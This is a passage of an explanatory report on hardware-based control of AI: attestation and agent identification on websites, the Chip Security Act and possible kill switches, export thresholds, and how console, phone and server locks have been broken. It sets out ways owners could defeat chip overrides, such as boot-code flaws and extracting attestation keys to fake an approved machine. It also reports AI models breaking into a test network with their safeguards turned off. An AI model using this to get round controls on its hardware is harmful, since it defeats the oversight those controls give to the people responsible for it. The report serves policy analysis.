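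GrapheneOS calls Google's test a "phony security check" that protects Google's licensing business. Keverenge confirms part of the complaint, noting that a phone running Android 12 or older can pass even the strongest level without recent security updates, while a fully updated phone with GrapheneOS fails the middle level. The check therefore measures Google's approval at least as much as security. GrapheneOS also claims to be much safer than Google's own system, but this is the project's judgement of its own work.

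A bank could accept GrapheneOS and still use attestation. Any Android developer can request the phone's hardware report directly, and the bank could add the key that signs GrapheneOS to its list of accepted systems. The longer Chinese version of the article on ASN Bank, *荷蘭 ASN Bank 的 Wero 付款與 Play Integrity 檢查* (2026), says the European Payments Initiative (EPI), which runs Wero, told users it doesn't do this because the direct report can't verify the integrity of the running operating system. That objection looks weak, since Google's documentation describes the report as a strong signal that the phone started with intact software. EPI's other explanation, that it is concentrating on the most widely used platforms, is more believable. It admits that this may exclude people who prefer something else. A bank that kept its own list would have to judge every new system and answer for mistakes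 in order to serve a small number of customers.

Some European companies have proposed replacing Google's check with their own, called Unified Attestation. GrapheneOS rejected this too, arguing that a list run by phone vendors would only add another gatekeeper, and that companies selling phones shouldn't decide which operating systems may run apps (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

### The dispute over trusted computing

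People made similar arguments about personal computers more than twenty years ago. In 1999 a group of companies including Intel, IBM and Microsoft began work on hardware that would let a PC attest to the software it was running, which they called trusted computing. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in a widely read FAQ that it would move control of a PC from its owner to the companies whose software it ran. Richard Stallman, founder of the free software movement, called it "treacherous computing" and warned in his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?* that such a machine would follow those companies' instructions even against its owner's wishes.

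Supporters replied that an owner could leave the hardware switched off. Anderson agreed, but expected that programs and services designed for trusted computing would then work less well for that owner, or stop working. His prediction describes the GrapheneOS user's position well, though it took much longer to come true on PCs. Stallman wrote in 2015 that the TPM had failed as a way to control what people ran, but changed his mind in 2022 after a newer version appeared.

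Rohlf (2024), a security engineer, points out that the CNAS and RAND chip designs combine remote attestation with tamper detection, which makes them conceptually very similar to digital rights management (DRM), the locks that companies put on films and music.

In 2023 Google proposed bringing attestation to ordinary websites through Web Environment Integrity, which would let a site ask a visitor's browser for a signed statement about the device and software it was running on. 9to5Google lists intended uses including detecting fake social media activity, stolen accounts and cheating in web games. Critics objected that this was DRM for the web. That November, Google's *Increasing trust for embedded media* (2023) announced that the company was dropping the proposal and would instead test a narrower check on video and audio embedded in Android apps. Apple was already using its own scheme, Private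 Access Tokens. *Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API* (2023) quotes a journalist who found Apple's scheme less worrying because far fewer people use Apple's browser than Google's.

A related check reappeared in April 2026, this time through the phone. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) describes a challenge in which a website shows suspicious visitors a QR code to scan as proof that a human is present. Google requires either an Apple device or an Android phone with a recent version of Google Play services. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cory Doctorow argues in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible* (2026) that this will make it much easier to block people who use alternative versions of Android. For now the check is experimental, and visitors can choose a visual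 or audio puzzle instead. If websites dropped the puzzles, someone at a home computer would need an approved phone to get in.

### What websites ask of agents in 2026

Doctorow notes that engineers have long called a browser a "user agent" because it acts for the person using it, not the website. An AI agent can do much more on its user's behalf, and website operators have begun to ask such agents to identify themselves.

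The main method is Web Bot Auth. An agent's operator publishes a public key on its own domain and signs each request with the matching private key (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). The website can then confirm who sent the request. This demands less than device attestation, because the signature identifies the operator but doesn't verify the hardware or software. By April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business were signing requests from their platforms, according to *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) by Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites. Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October, though Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that few requests carried a signature by the end of the month.

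An owner who runs OpenClaw at home could also buy a domain, publish a key and sign requests. A website could then recognise the agent when it returned, but would have no particular reason to trust it. Cloudflare keeps a directory of signed agents that website owners can use to decide which agents to admit, and operators have to apply and comply with Cloudflare's policy. Lee's *The age of agents* names the first four entries, from August 2025. They were ChatGPT's agent, two companies that provide cloud browsers, and Goose, an open-source agent designed to run locally, so software of this kind can be listed. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that although anyone can use the signing method, the system that determines whether a signature counts is centralised and curated.

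Signatures are still mostly optional. Cloudflare announced an identity scheme for agents in August, and Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*, notes that agents need not use it. Stricter rules may follow. Google's Fraud Defense already lets websites allow or block agents by identity. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, recommends "No signature, no entry" for requests from agents. Loosemore also warns that some agents work inside their owner's browser and may look exactly like the customer. For those, the briefing suggests limits on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person and a way to undo what the agent did, all of which a bank could apply without knowing what computer the agent runs on.

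Websites can block agents from well-known companies as well as self-hosted ones. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a machine-written summary of a TechCrunch article, says that Amazon deliberately blocked Meta's Muse from its shop, and that bot checks accidentally stopped agents even on the site of Walmart, a partner. Unlike the private owner of a self-hosted agent, though, Meta can negotiate with Walmart.

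Cloudflare and several browser makers are working on a method that might suit owners better. Under Private Access Control Tokens, a site that knows a user well would issue anonymous tokens, which the user's browser could show other sites to prove that a person, or an agent acting for one, was behind the request. TechSpot (2026) reports that the proposal covers AI agents running in a local browser under their user's supervision, and says the system should not exclude particular devices. It is still unclear who would qualify for a token. Cloudflare admits that a system built to prove one thing can later require another, and that issuers might one day give tokens only to devices with attestation. It says the industry should stop if attestation from particular manufacturers becomes the only workable signal.

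The demands differ a good deal in what they would mean for an agent at home:

| What the service asks for | What it proves | Could a self-hosted agent provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Password or access key | The account holder gave it access | Yes |
| Signed web requests | Which operator sent them | Yes, but the service may not recognise the operator |
| Anonymous token | Someone the service trusts has vouched for the user | Perhaps, once the system exists |
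| QR code scan | A person with a compatible phone is present | No, the owner has to do it |
| Device attestation | The hardware and software are on an approved list | Only from an approved machine |

### An agent that runs and can't do its job

Suppose an owner asks a home agent to arrange a move to a new flat. The agent can probably read the landlord's emails and compare removal firms' prices, because ordinary mail accounts and most websites accept any computer. But the chosen firm's booking page might show a QR code. The owner might also have to pay the deposit through a banking app and submit the new address through an official identity wallet, both of which require the device verdict. The owner would have to do these steps by hand, even though the model was working perfectly.

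A task that depends on several services can fail often even if each service refuses the agent only occasionally. If each of five services has a 10% chance of refusing the agent, all five will accept it about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 30% each, that falls to 17%. These figures assume the refusals are independent. If all five services relied on the same verdict from Google, they would all accept the agent or all refuse it, and one change to the verdict's definition could make them all refuse an agent they had previously accepted.

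The owner can get around much of this with an unmodified phone. The agent prepares the payment on the home computer and the owner approves it on the phone, a step many people would want anyway. Letting the agent operate the phone by itself would be less reliable. A bank can use Play Integrity to detect whether another app is capturing the screen or drawing over it, and an agent that operates a phone by reading its screen may well need such an app.

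Exclusion of this kind works as an override even though nobody touches the owner's chip. It is harder to escape than an expired licence because an owner whose chip has stopped can copy the agent to a spare GPU, whereas a second modified computer will fail the same check as the first. But it is less complete, since the agent can still write, search its owner's files and use any service that doesn't require attestation. How much the owner loses depends on whether another bank or shop will serve them.

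The two kinds of control could also be combined. A chip that enforced rules on models, as flexHEG would, could attest that it was running an approved model, and a government could require banks to ask for that proof before accepting instructions from an agent. Owners could still run any model on any chip, but an agent without the proof could not spend money through a bank. The rule would need the cooperation of banks, which governments already regulate closely, but it would not require a licence server or the power to switch anything off.

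## Which chips the rules cover

No US law yet requires a gaming computer to contain an override or respond to a location check. The bill that comes closest, the Chip Security Act, would apply to data-centre chips that leave the United States. It would not cover most private owners, but a later rule or a second-hand purchase could bring some of them under it.

### From a House bill to the defence bill

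Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. In *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the committee said the bill was for advanced chips "we export abroad" and presented it as a way to keep them from China's military.

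On 28 June Huizenga offered the Act as an addition to the annual defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Under this text, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes to a foreign country or changes hands within one. The mechanism has to let someone verify that the chip has not illegally reached a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary names. The text allows several kinds:

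- Inspectors could periodically visit the buyer's site and count the chips.
- An American company, or another body the Secretary considers reliable, could periodically confirm that all the chips are accounted for. The text calls this an attestation, but it is a company's statement and not a signed report from the hardware.
- The chip could answer pings from a landmark server.
- The Secretary could accept any other method that gives "significant confidence".

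Only the pings require the chip itself to do anything. An exporter could comply through inspections alone if the Secretary allowed it. A failed check would not stop the chip from working, but the final rule might require someone to report the failure to BIS, the export-control agency, after allowing time for repairs.

The table shows the deadlines, with dates that assume the Act becomes law on 31 December 2026.

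| Time allowed | Latest date | What the Secretary does |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 29 July 2027 | Reports to Congress on which mechanisms to use |
| 270 days | 27 September 2027 | Proposes regulations |
| One year | 31 December 2027 | Issues the final rule and requires mechanisms on exports |
| Two years, then yearly for three more | 31 December 2028 to 2031 | Studies stronger mechanisms |
| Two years after a study | 31 December 2033, if the last study counts | May require stronger mechanisms |

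These deadlines are looser than the original ones. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the 2025 bill allowed 180 days for the main requirement and obliged the Secretary to impose the stronger mechanisms ("shall", not "may"). Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, also points out that companies could prepare for "periodic" inspections by moving incriminating chips elsewhere.

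The final text of the annual defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), appeared on 8 December, and the House could vote on it that week. The bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed the chip measures five days earlier, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress nearly always passes the annual defence bill, so some tracking requirement will probably become law.

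The wording may have changed since June. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill's separate measure on chipmaking equipment was weaker than the original. The June text is good evidence of what Huizenga and his allies were willing to require, but weaker evidence of exactly which exemptions will apply.

### Kill switches and later additions

A clause in the June text seems to rule out an override. It says that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing makes a chip stop working outside a permitted area.

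The clause is weaker than a ban. Even without a direction from Congress, the Secretary may still be free to require a kill switch if another part of the text gives that power, and the part on stronger mechanisms might. That part requires the Secretary to examine ways of preventing the "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of covered chips, and an expiring licence is one such way. After each study, the Secretary may require "enhanced" or "additional" mechanisms on exported chips. A separate clause preserves the Secretary's existing powers under the export control law of 2018.

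A chipmaker would have a reasonable argument for challenging a kill-switch requirement in court, because the law would be about detecting smuggled chips and Congress would have said in it that it was not asking for kill switches. The studies must also consider whether each method would slow the chips or introduce new security weaknesses. A kill switch therefore looks very unlikely in the first set of rules, and possible but legally doubtful in a later one.

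Private owners have firmer protection. The definition of a covered product leaves out anything "not designed or marketed for use in a data center", and the Secretary must keep revising it so that it covers only data-centre products. The duty also applies only when a chip goes abroad or changes hands there. Someone in Ohio with an RTX 5090 is therefore outside the Act on both counts, while someone in Osaka with the same card relies only on the exemption for products not meant for data centres.

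The Secretary could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty. The record could also help an authoriser refuse a licence to one chip without stopping the others, which Petrie's main embedded design can't do.

### The industry's objection and a stricter bill

The Semiconductor Industry Association has objected that tracking might be infeasible, but Congressman Foster says Nvidia privately told him otherwise. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) quotes him describing the company's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

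Trade associations also argued that the technology should first be "validated at a global deployment scale". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. It adds that Nvidia itself has called location checks in software "technically feasible to develop". The group's objection is reasonable, but a smaller trial could still measure how easily owners might cheat, which the H100 demonstration did not do.

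Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign customers has further weakened the industry's argument that chip tracking is infeasible. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the tool's records feed into BIS audits and that Nvidia also supports putting new rules on remote access to chips into law.

Foster intends to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America. Before Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act, Reuters reported that Foster wanted similar rules to stop chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls.

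This would be an override of the kind Petrie designed. Whether it applied to chips in people's homes would depend largely on how the bill defined an advanced GPU. Congress could limit the term to data-centre products, as Huizenga's June text does, or use the performance thresholds in the export rules, which some gaming cards exceed.

### How a gaming card becomes a controlled export

The US export control list sorts products into numbered categories. Category 3A090 contains advanced AI chips, and 4A090 contains computers built with them. BIS revised the test for 3A090 in October 2023, making it depend mainly on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

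TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the category even if its maker sells it for games. BIS also controls some slower chips that pack a lot of computing into a small area, but it exempts those not designed or marketed for data centres. The table applies the formula to Nvidia's published speeds for 8-bit operations.

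| Chip | Trillions of operations a second | TPP | Reaches 4,800? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (data centre) | 1,979 | 15,832 | Yes |
| A100 (data centre) | 624 | 4,992 | Yes |
| RTX 5090 (gaming) | 838 | 6,704 | Yes |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 661 | 5,288 | Yes |
| RTX 4090D (gaming, for China) | 588 | 4,704 | No |

After the rule restricted exports of the RTX 4090 to China, Nvidia made the 4090D for Chinese buyers, slowing it just enough to fall below the performance threshold. Export controls have thus already changed what some gamers can buy. But an export licence only permits a product to be shipped. The chip doesn't need to receive a licence to work, so someone who already owns a 4090 can keep using it without one.

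The category matters to owners because legislators can reuse it. Huizenga's June text starts from 3A090 and related categories, then exempts chips that aren't for data centres. If Foster's bill used the same categories but not the exemption, it would cover the RTX 4090 and 5090 without naming them. If it also applied inside the United States, it could require an American gamer to have a licence for a card that had never left the country.

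TPP is also a poor guide to what a home agent can do, because it doesn't count memory. Apple has sold a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory that its graphics cores can use. The computer's TPP is far below 4,800, but it could hold fourteen copies of the 35-gigabyte compressed version of Llama 3.3. An RTX 5090 gaming card would run many models faster, but it can't hold even one copy. A rule based on TPP could restrict the gaming card but not the computer, which can run much larger models.

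### Sixteen H100s

Some proposals would cover chips wherever they are, but only in clusters above a certain size. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. It would require monitoring of chip clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. At Burga's price of $25,000 each, 16 H100s would cost about $400,000.

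By TPP, one RTX 5090 equals about 0.42 of an H100, so an owner would need 38 RTX 5090s to exceed the limit. Together they would draw nearly 22 kilowatts at full power, about as much as two fast home chargers for electric cars. An owner with one card, or even four, would be far below the limit.

However, the treaty's members might lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms. They would have to halve it six times before it covered a single RTX 5090, which would take six years if they halved it every year and twelve if they halved it every two years. Newer gaming cards would probably be faster, so they would reach the limit sooner.

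*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, proposes that data-centre chips contain mechanisms that would let the United States or China halt them. Consumer chips would stay as they are unless production roughly doubled, in which case manufacturers would have to redesign them. Such an increase might mean that people were using gaming cards to replace controlled data-centre chips, a possibility that also worries O'Gara and colleagues.

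This trigger depends on the whole market, so an individual owner could not avoid it. Growth of 20% a year would double output in just under four years, even if every extra card went to someone who only played games. The redesign would not change cards people had already bought, though, unless the plan included a way to update or replace them.

### Cards without the mechanism

The installed base, meaning the chips already sold and in use, limits every proposal that relies on new hardware. Suppose every gaming card sold from January 2030 contained an override, and each year owners replaced a fifth of the older cards still in use. The share of older cards remaining after a given number of years would be:

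share remaining = 0.8^years

About half of the cards without an override would still be working after three years, a third after five and 11% after ten. If there were 50 million at the start, more than 5 million would still be working in 2040. The number would be higher if owners kept their old cards to avoid the override. A firmware update could lower it, but only if owners chose to install it.

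Old cards also become more useful as developers release better models of a given size. An RTX 5090 bought in 2025 may run a much more capable agent in 2030. It would still fall behind newer cards, because its memory is fixed and Nvidia will eventually stop updating its drivers, but that might not matter for sorting mail or comparing prices.

The same rate of chip replacement can be fast enough for a treaty on large training runs and much too slow to control personal agents. A large training run needs a substantial share of the world's computing power. If that power doubled every year and every new chip had an override, chips without one would provide only an eighth of it after three years, which might be low enough for a treaty. But someone who wants to run a personal agent without an override needs only one old card, which would still work however small that share became.

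Hardware controls would spread only as people replaced their chips, whereas open weights can spread around the world in a day. For years after the controls began, anyone with an older card could download a newly released open model and run it without them. This weakens the argument of *The Open-Weight Paradox*, in which Gomes prefers hardware controls to limits on releasing open weights.

Manufacturers outside the regime create a further gap. US rules can easily reach Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which are American companies, but not Huawei. To account for this, Huizenga's June text would require an annual comparison of foreign and American chips. It would also let the Secretary waive the Act's requirements if they unduly burden US competitiveness and several other conditions are met. One is that other export powers have failed to deal with a large volume of foreign chips outside the rules. Congress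 would get at least 30 days' notice of a waiver.

An owner could use a foreign chip only if it was for sale locally and worked with the software the agent needed. Governments can also keep foreign products out. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the same defence bill would ban Chinese vehicles from the United States until at least 2042, and Congress could treat unlicensed chips the same way. A ban would be more effective at stopping shops from selling the chips than at stopping travellers from bringing them home.

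### Data-centre chips in the home

Data centres eventually sell or scrap their old chips. Hobbyists already buy retired Nvidia cards such as the Tesla P40, released in 2016, because they offer a lot of memory for the price. Some H100s are cards that fit into an ordinary workstation, although they need extra cooling. A used one, with 80 gigabytes of memory, could hold models too large for a single RTX 5090.

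The exemption in Huizenga's June text depends on what a chip was designed and marketed for, so the Act would still cover an H100 used at home. If a company in Germany imported one in 2028 and sold it to a student in Berlin in 2033, the sale would be an in-country transfer under export law, because the chip would have a new user in the same foreign country. The chip would need a working security mechanism at the time of the sale, and the Secretary could add the student's name and address to the record.

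The student might have to keep the computer online if the mechanism was a ping, or have somebody visit the flat if it was inspection. Neither seems worth an inspector's time for one old chip, and the Secretary could write the rules to avoid this. The requirement would not apply to an identical H100 that had never left Chicago, although Nvidia might well install the same firmware in both chips.

A built-in override would have a larger effect. Under Plan A, the United States or China could still halt a data-centre chip after its sale to a private owner, unless someone with the right keys had removed the restriction. Home users might buy these chips used as the cheapest way to run a large model, so they could acquire chips with overrides even if manufacturers never put one in a gaming card.

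## How long hardware locks have held against owners

Someone who buys a used H100 with a built-in override can open it up and study it at home for years. Any override in a private home has to withstand this for as long as the chip is useful. Home GPUs don't yet need expiring licences, so the best evidence on how long such a lock would last comes from game consoles and phones. Their makers use secure boot to keep owners from running unapproved software, and hobbyists have spent more than twenty years trying to get past it.

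Owners have usually managed to break hardware locks. Chen, a Microsoft security engineer, observed in the 2019 talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that people had modified every earlier game console to play pirated games. Microsoft's Xbox One had by then been on sale for nearly six years without being modified this way, and its hardware defences lasted another six.

### Consoles and phones up to 2026

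The table gives the best-documented break of each device, though some devices had smaller or temporary breaks earlier. Nobody has a reliable count of the owners who used these breaks, partly because piracy is illegal, so the last column shows which owners could have used them. The console entries draw mainly on *Breaking the console*, a history by Prado, an embedded-systems engineer. People have jailbroken iPhones (removed Apple's limits on what the phones can run) since 2007, mostly through software flaws that Apple later fixed. The iPhone rows therefore cover only flaws in the permanent start-up code, except for the newest models, which had no public jailbreak of any kind.

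| Device | On sale from | Main public break | Work on each unit | Could an update repair it? | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | 2011 | Fitting cheap extra hardware | No | Owners who altered their console or paid someone to |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | December 2010 | None | Not fully | Owners of consoles that trusted Sony's leaked key |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | Skilled electrical work | No | A few experts with the original model |
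| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | 2018 | A cheap accessory | No | Owners of millions of early consoles |
| Nintendo Switch 2 | June 2025 | No full break by July 2026 | | | Nobody yet |
| iPhone 4S to iPhone X | 2011 to 2017 | 2019 | A cable to a computer | No | Owners of any of these models |
| iPhone XS to iPhone 11 | 2018 to 2019 | June 2026 | Physical access | No | Potentially millions, but there was no ready-made tool by August 2026 |
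| iPhone 16 and 17 | 2024 and 2025 | None by August 2026 | | | Nobody yet |

A mistake in how Sony produced signatures for the PlayStation 3 allowed outsiders to calculate its private signing key. The researcher George Hotz published the key, and anyone could then sign software that existing consoles would accept. Sony could not easily cancel the key because the consoles' start-up process depended on it. An authoriser whose key leaked would have the same problem with Petrie's main security blocks, which also can't accept a new key.

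The Xbox One lasted much longer. Its designers assumed from the start that the owner was the attacker, and they trusted only the processor because an owner could tamper with or imitate every other part. According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), they aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) explains that Microsoft could replace each layer of software, so breaking one version did not open the next. Only a tiny piece of start-up code was permanent, and the researcher Markus Gaasedelen eventually got in through it. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) calls his method impractical for widespread use.

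However, the Xbox One may have held out for twelve years as much because attackers had less motive as because it was well engineered. From 2016, Microsoft let owners switch an ordinary console into a developer mode and run their own programs, so hobbyists who didn't want pirated games had less reason to attack it. Researchers had also broken into part of its running system by 2024, as Prado notes, but they had not defeated the start-up lock.

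Recent locks have generally lasted longer than early ones, but not always. The Switch's lock lasted only about a year, even though the console came out more than three years after the Xbox One. Nvidia designed the Switch's chip, so even a large chipmaker's experience doesn't guarantee a lasting lock. The Switch 2's lock has held up better so far. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers discover Nintendo Switch 2 exploit one day after launch* describes a minor flaw that let someone display custom graphics. In July 2026 a developer announced a flaw affecting every version of the console's software, but Notebookcheck's *Switch 2* reports that it is confined to one app and doesn't allow piracy. Developers quoted in Sabi's *Nintendo Switch 2 Hack Still Years Away* (2026) expect a real break to take years.

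The PlayStation 5, on sale since November 2020, is somewhere in between. Its start-up keys leaked around New Year 2026, and HotHardware's *Sony Faces Unpatchable PS5 Jailbreak Threat After ROM Keys Leak* says that only new hardware could fix this. Gfinity Esports' *The PS5 Inches Closer to a Full Jailbreak After ROM Keys Leak* points out that the keys let researchers read the start-up code and look for flaws in it, but don't alone let anyone run unapproved software.

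This record covers only public breaks. Criminals, intelligence agencies and the companies that sell to them have good reasons to keep theirs secret. In October 2026 Apple fixed a flaw in older iPhones that someone may already have used in targeted attacks, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026). A lock with no publicly known break may therefore have held against most owners but not against a government.

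### Flaws in permanent code

The first code a phone runs is part of the chip itself, and every later step of secure boot depends on it. Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) explains that nobody can change this code after manufacture. That keeps attackers from rewriting it but also prevents the maker from fixing a mistake.

Twice in recent years, Apple phones have had a boot flaw that software updates can't fix. The 2019 flaw affected phones from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X, and Apple closed it only in newer chips. The newer A12 and A13 chips have a different flaw, which the security company Paradigm Shift published on 18 June 2026. Paganini (2026), in *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices*, notes that the affected phones will have it for the rest of their working lives. TechRepublic's *New Apple Exploit Exposes Millions of iPhones Worldwide,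 No Software Fix Available* (2026) adds that an attacker needs physical access to the phone, which its owner already has.

Gizchina's *Apple's Newest Unpatchable Exploit Hits iPhone XR to iPhone 11* (2026) says that the iPhone 12 and later models are immune, and that the flaw does not give direct access to the separate processor that protects passcodes and encrypted data. A licence check on a similar separate processor in a GPU might likewise survive a flaw in the GPU's main start-up code.

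The longer a flaw stays hidden, the more chips it affects, so a lock can work well for years and then fail on most of the chips it was meant to control. If a manufacturer sold 10 million locked gaming cards a year, someone found a permanent flaw after three years, and corrected cards reached shops a year later, 40 million cards would have the flaw. If it stayed hidden for eight years, the total would be 90 million, although owners would have retired many of the older cards by then.

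### Updates and online bans

A method of breaking a lock often works only on old software. The first jailbreak for iOS 26 arrived in August 2026, 326 days after Apple released the system. iClarified's *iPhone Jailbreak Guide* shows that it worked only on versions 26.0 and 26.0.1, and only on phones and tablets with older chips. On the iPhone 12 to the iPhone 15, the newest version with a public jailbreak was iOS 17.3.1, from February 2024. An owner who had installed a later update usually couldn't go back, because Apple stops signing old versions.

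Someone who wants to jailbreak a phone may therefore have to refuse updates for a year or more and hope that a tool appears. The phone keeps working during that time, but the owner of a chip with an expiring licence would not have that time if the authoriser renewed licences only for chips with current firmware.

Makers also punish owners who break these locks. Prado notes that a jailbroken PlayStation 4 loses access to Sony's online network, and thinks most online players would not give that up. Nintendo has gone further with the Switch 2, whose user agreement lets the company disable a modified console completely, according to Notebookcheck. TechInsights' *Nintendo Switches to a Custom NVIDIA Tegra for the Switch 2* (2026) puts sales at 17.37 million by the end of 2025, so millions of households already own a computer that its maker claims the right to turn off. Unlike an expiring licence,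 this power requires Nintendo to detect the modification and get a command to the console.

An online ban would matter less to someone running an agent at home, because the agent doesn't need a network account with Nvidia and its owner could download open weights and drivers without registering the card. Banks and shops could impose a similar penalty by demanding attestation, if the attestation was reliable.

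### Attestation on server hardware

In 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that an attack called TEE.fail could defeat attestation on current Intel and AMD servers, and on Nvidia GPUs that relied on them. The attack requires physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for this because its product was not meant to resist physical attacks, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. KU Leuven (2025), which announced a second attack that year, says the weakness lies in the hardware and has no easy fix. New chips may offer a remedy, since an older Intel design for consumer computers resisted this type of attack (*TEE Anchor*, 2026).

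The companies' position is reasonable for a cloud provider with guarded premises, and *TEE Anchor* also describes such machines as harder to attack. But it makes little sense for an override, because the person the override is supposed to control has physical access to the chip. An owner who extracted a chip's attestation key could make an unapproved machine look approved to a bank, or to an authoriser checking its location. Some attacks don't even require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers obtained the root secret of an older AMD server processor using only software.

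These attacks are strong evidence against relying on current attestation in private homes and weaker evidence against designs such as flexHEG, which would put the whole device in a tamper-detecting enclosure. But nobody has tested a finished flexHEG device against a determined owner.

### What would be different for an AI chip

A break is worth developing when

(development cost ÷ number of chips opened) + cost per chip < value of opening a chip

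If hobbyists spend $1 million worth of their time finding a way to break a lock, and 100,000 owners then use it with free software, the cost is $10 per card. Nearly anyone who wanted an unlicensed agent would find that worthwhile. If each card also needed $1,000 of skilled physical work, most owners would instead buy an older card without the lock. The Xbox One is close to the second case.

Smugglers have much more at stake. At $25,000 each, 10,000 H100s are worth $250 million. A group that spent $20 million on a method of breaking the lock and another $1,000 applying it to each chip would spend only $3,000 per chip in total. Stopping such a group would take a far stronger lock than Microsoft's $600 target required.

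Smugglers would also have no reason to publish their method. Console hackers usually publish theirs, because they want recognition or want to help others, and this is how one person's discovery reaches millions of owners. A method that smugglers kept secret could defeat an export control while leaving every private owner locked out.

Hobbyists might be less interested in unlocking AI chips than consoles if the lock affected only a few people. A throttle that slowed language models but not games would annoy fewer owners than a lock that stopped the chip completely. Nvidia's mining limiter also affected only some owners, but they could earn money by removing it, and its revised version lasted about a year.

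A licence needs regular renewal, whereas most console owners have to defeat a lock only once. Renewal helps the authoriser if the owner can only trick the chip into accepting one extra licence, because the trick has to work again every time. It doesn't help if the owner has disabled the circuit that checks licences, because the chip will keep running even if the authoriser refuses to renew. Petrie's thousands of redundant security blocks are meant to make disabling the check impractical.

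The console record therefore suggests that a single, conventional lock on a gaming card could hold for anywhere from about a year to more than twelve years. It provides little direct evidence about Petrie's embedded design, because no console has worked that way and no prototype exists to attack.

### AI systems that find security flaws

These locks all faced mainly human attackers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 1 December 2026 that AI systems can now carry out some difficult attacks alone. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, although AISI had not planted a way in.

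AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off both models' cyber safeguards. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave Astra a head start.

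This shows a large increase in ability, but a company network is a different target from a chip lock. A network contains many programs, accounts and settings, and one weakness may be enough to begin an attack. A lock's permanent code can be very small, and an attacker may need laboratory equipment to study it.

Tests by the security company Irregular are somewhat closer to breaking a hardware lock because they include real hardware as well as software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39% of the company's hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

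Apple spent five years developing a hardware-assisted protection against memory flaws for its M5 and A19 chips, according to the security company Calif. TechRadar reports that Calif's researchers, with help from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, built a working attack on a Mac with that protection in five days. iDrop News' *The Ghost in the Machine* stresses that skilled people worked alongside the model. The attack gave a program extra privileges on a Mac that was already running, but it did not defeat secure boot.

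Owners may soon be able to get similar help without asking an AI company. The Decoder reports that open-weight models match the cyber performance of the best closed models from four months earlier, and that the safeguards on closed models don't reliably carry over to open ones. AISI says the lag was 6 to 10 months in 2025, and cautions that the newer figure doesn't show whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in spring 2026.

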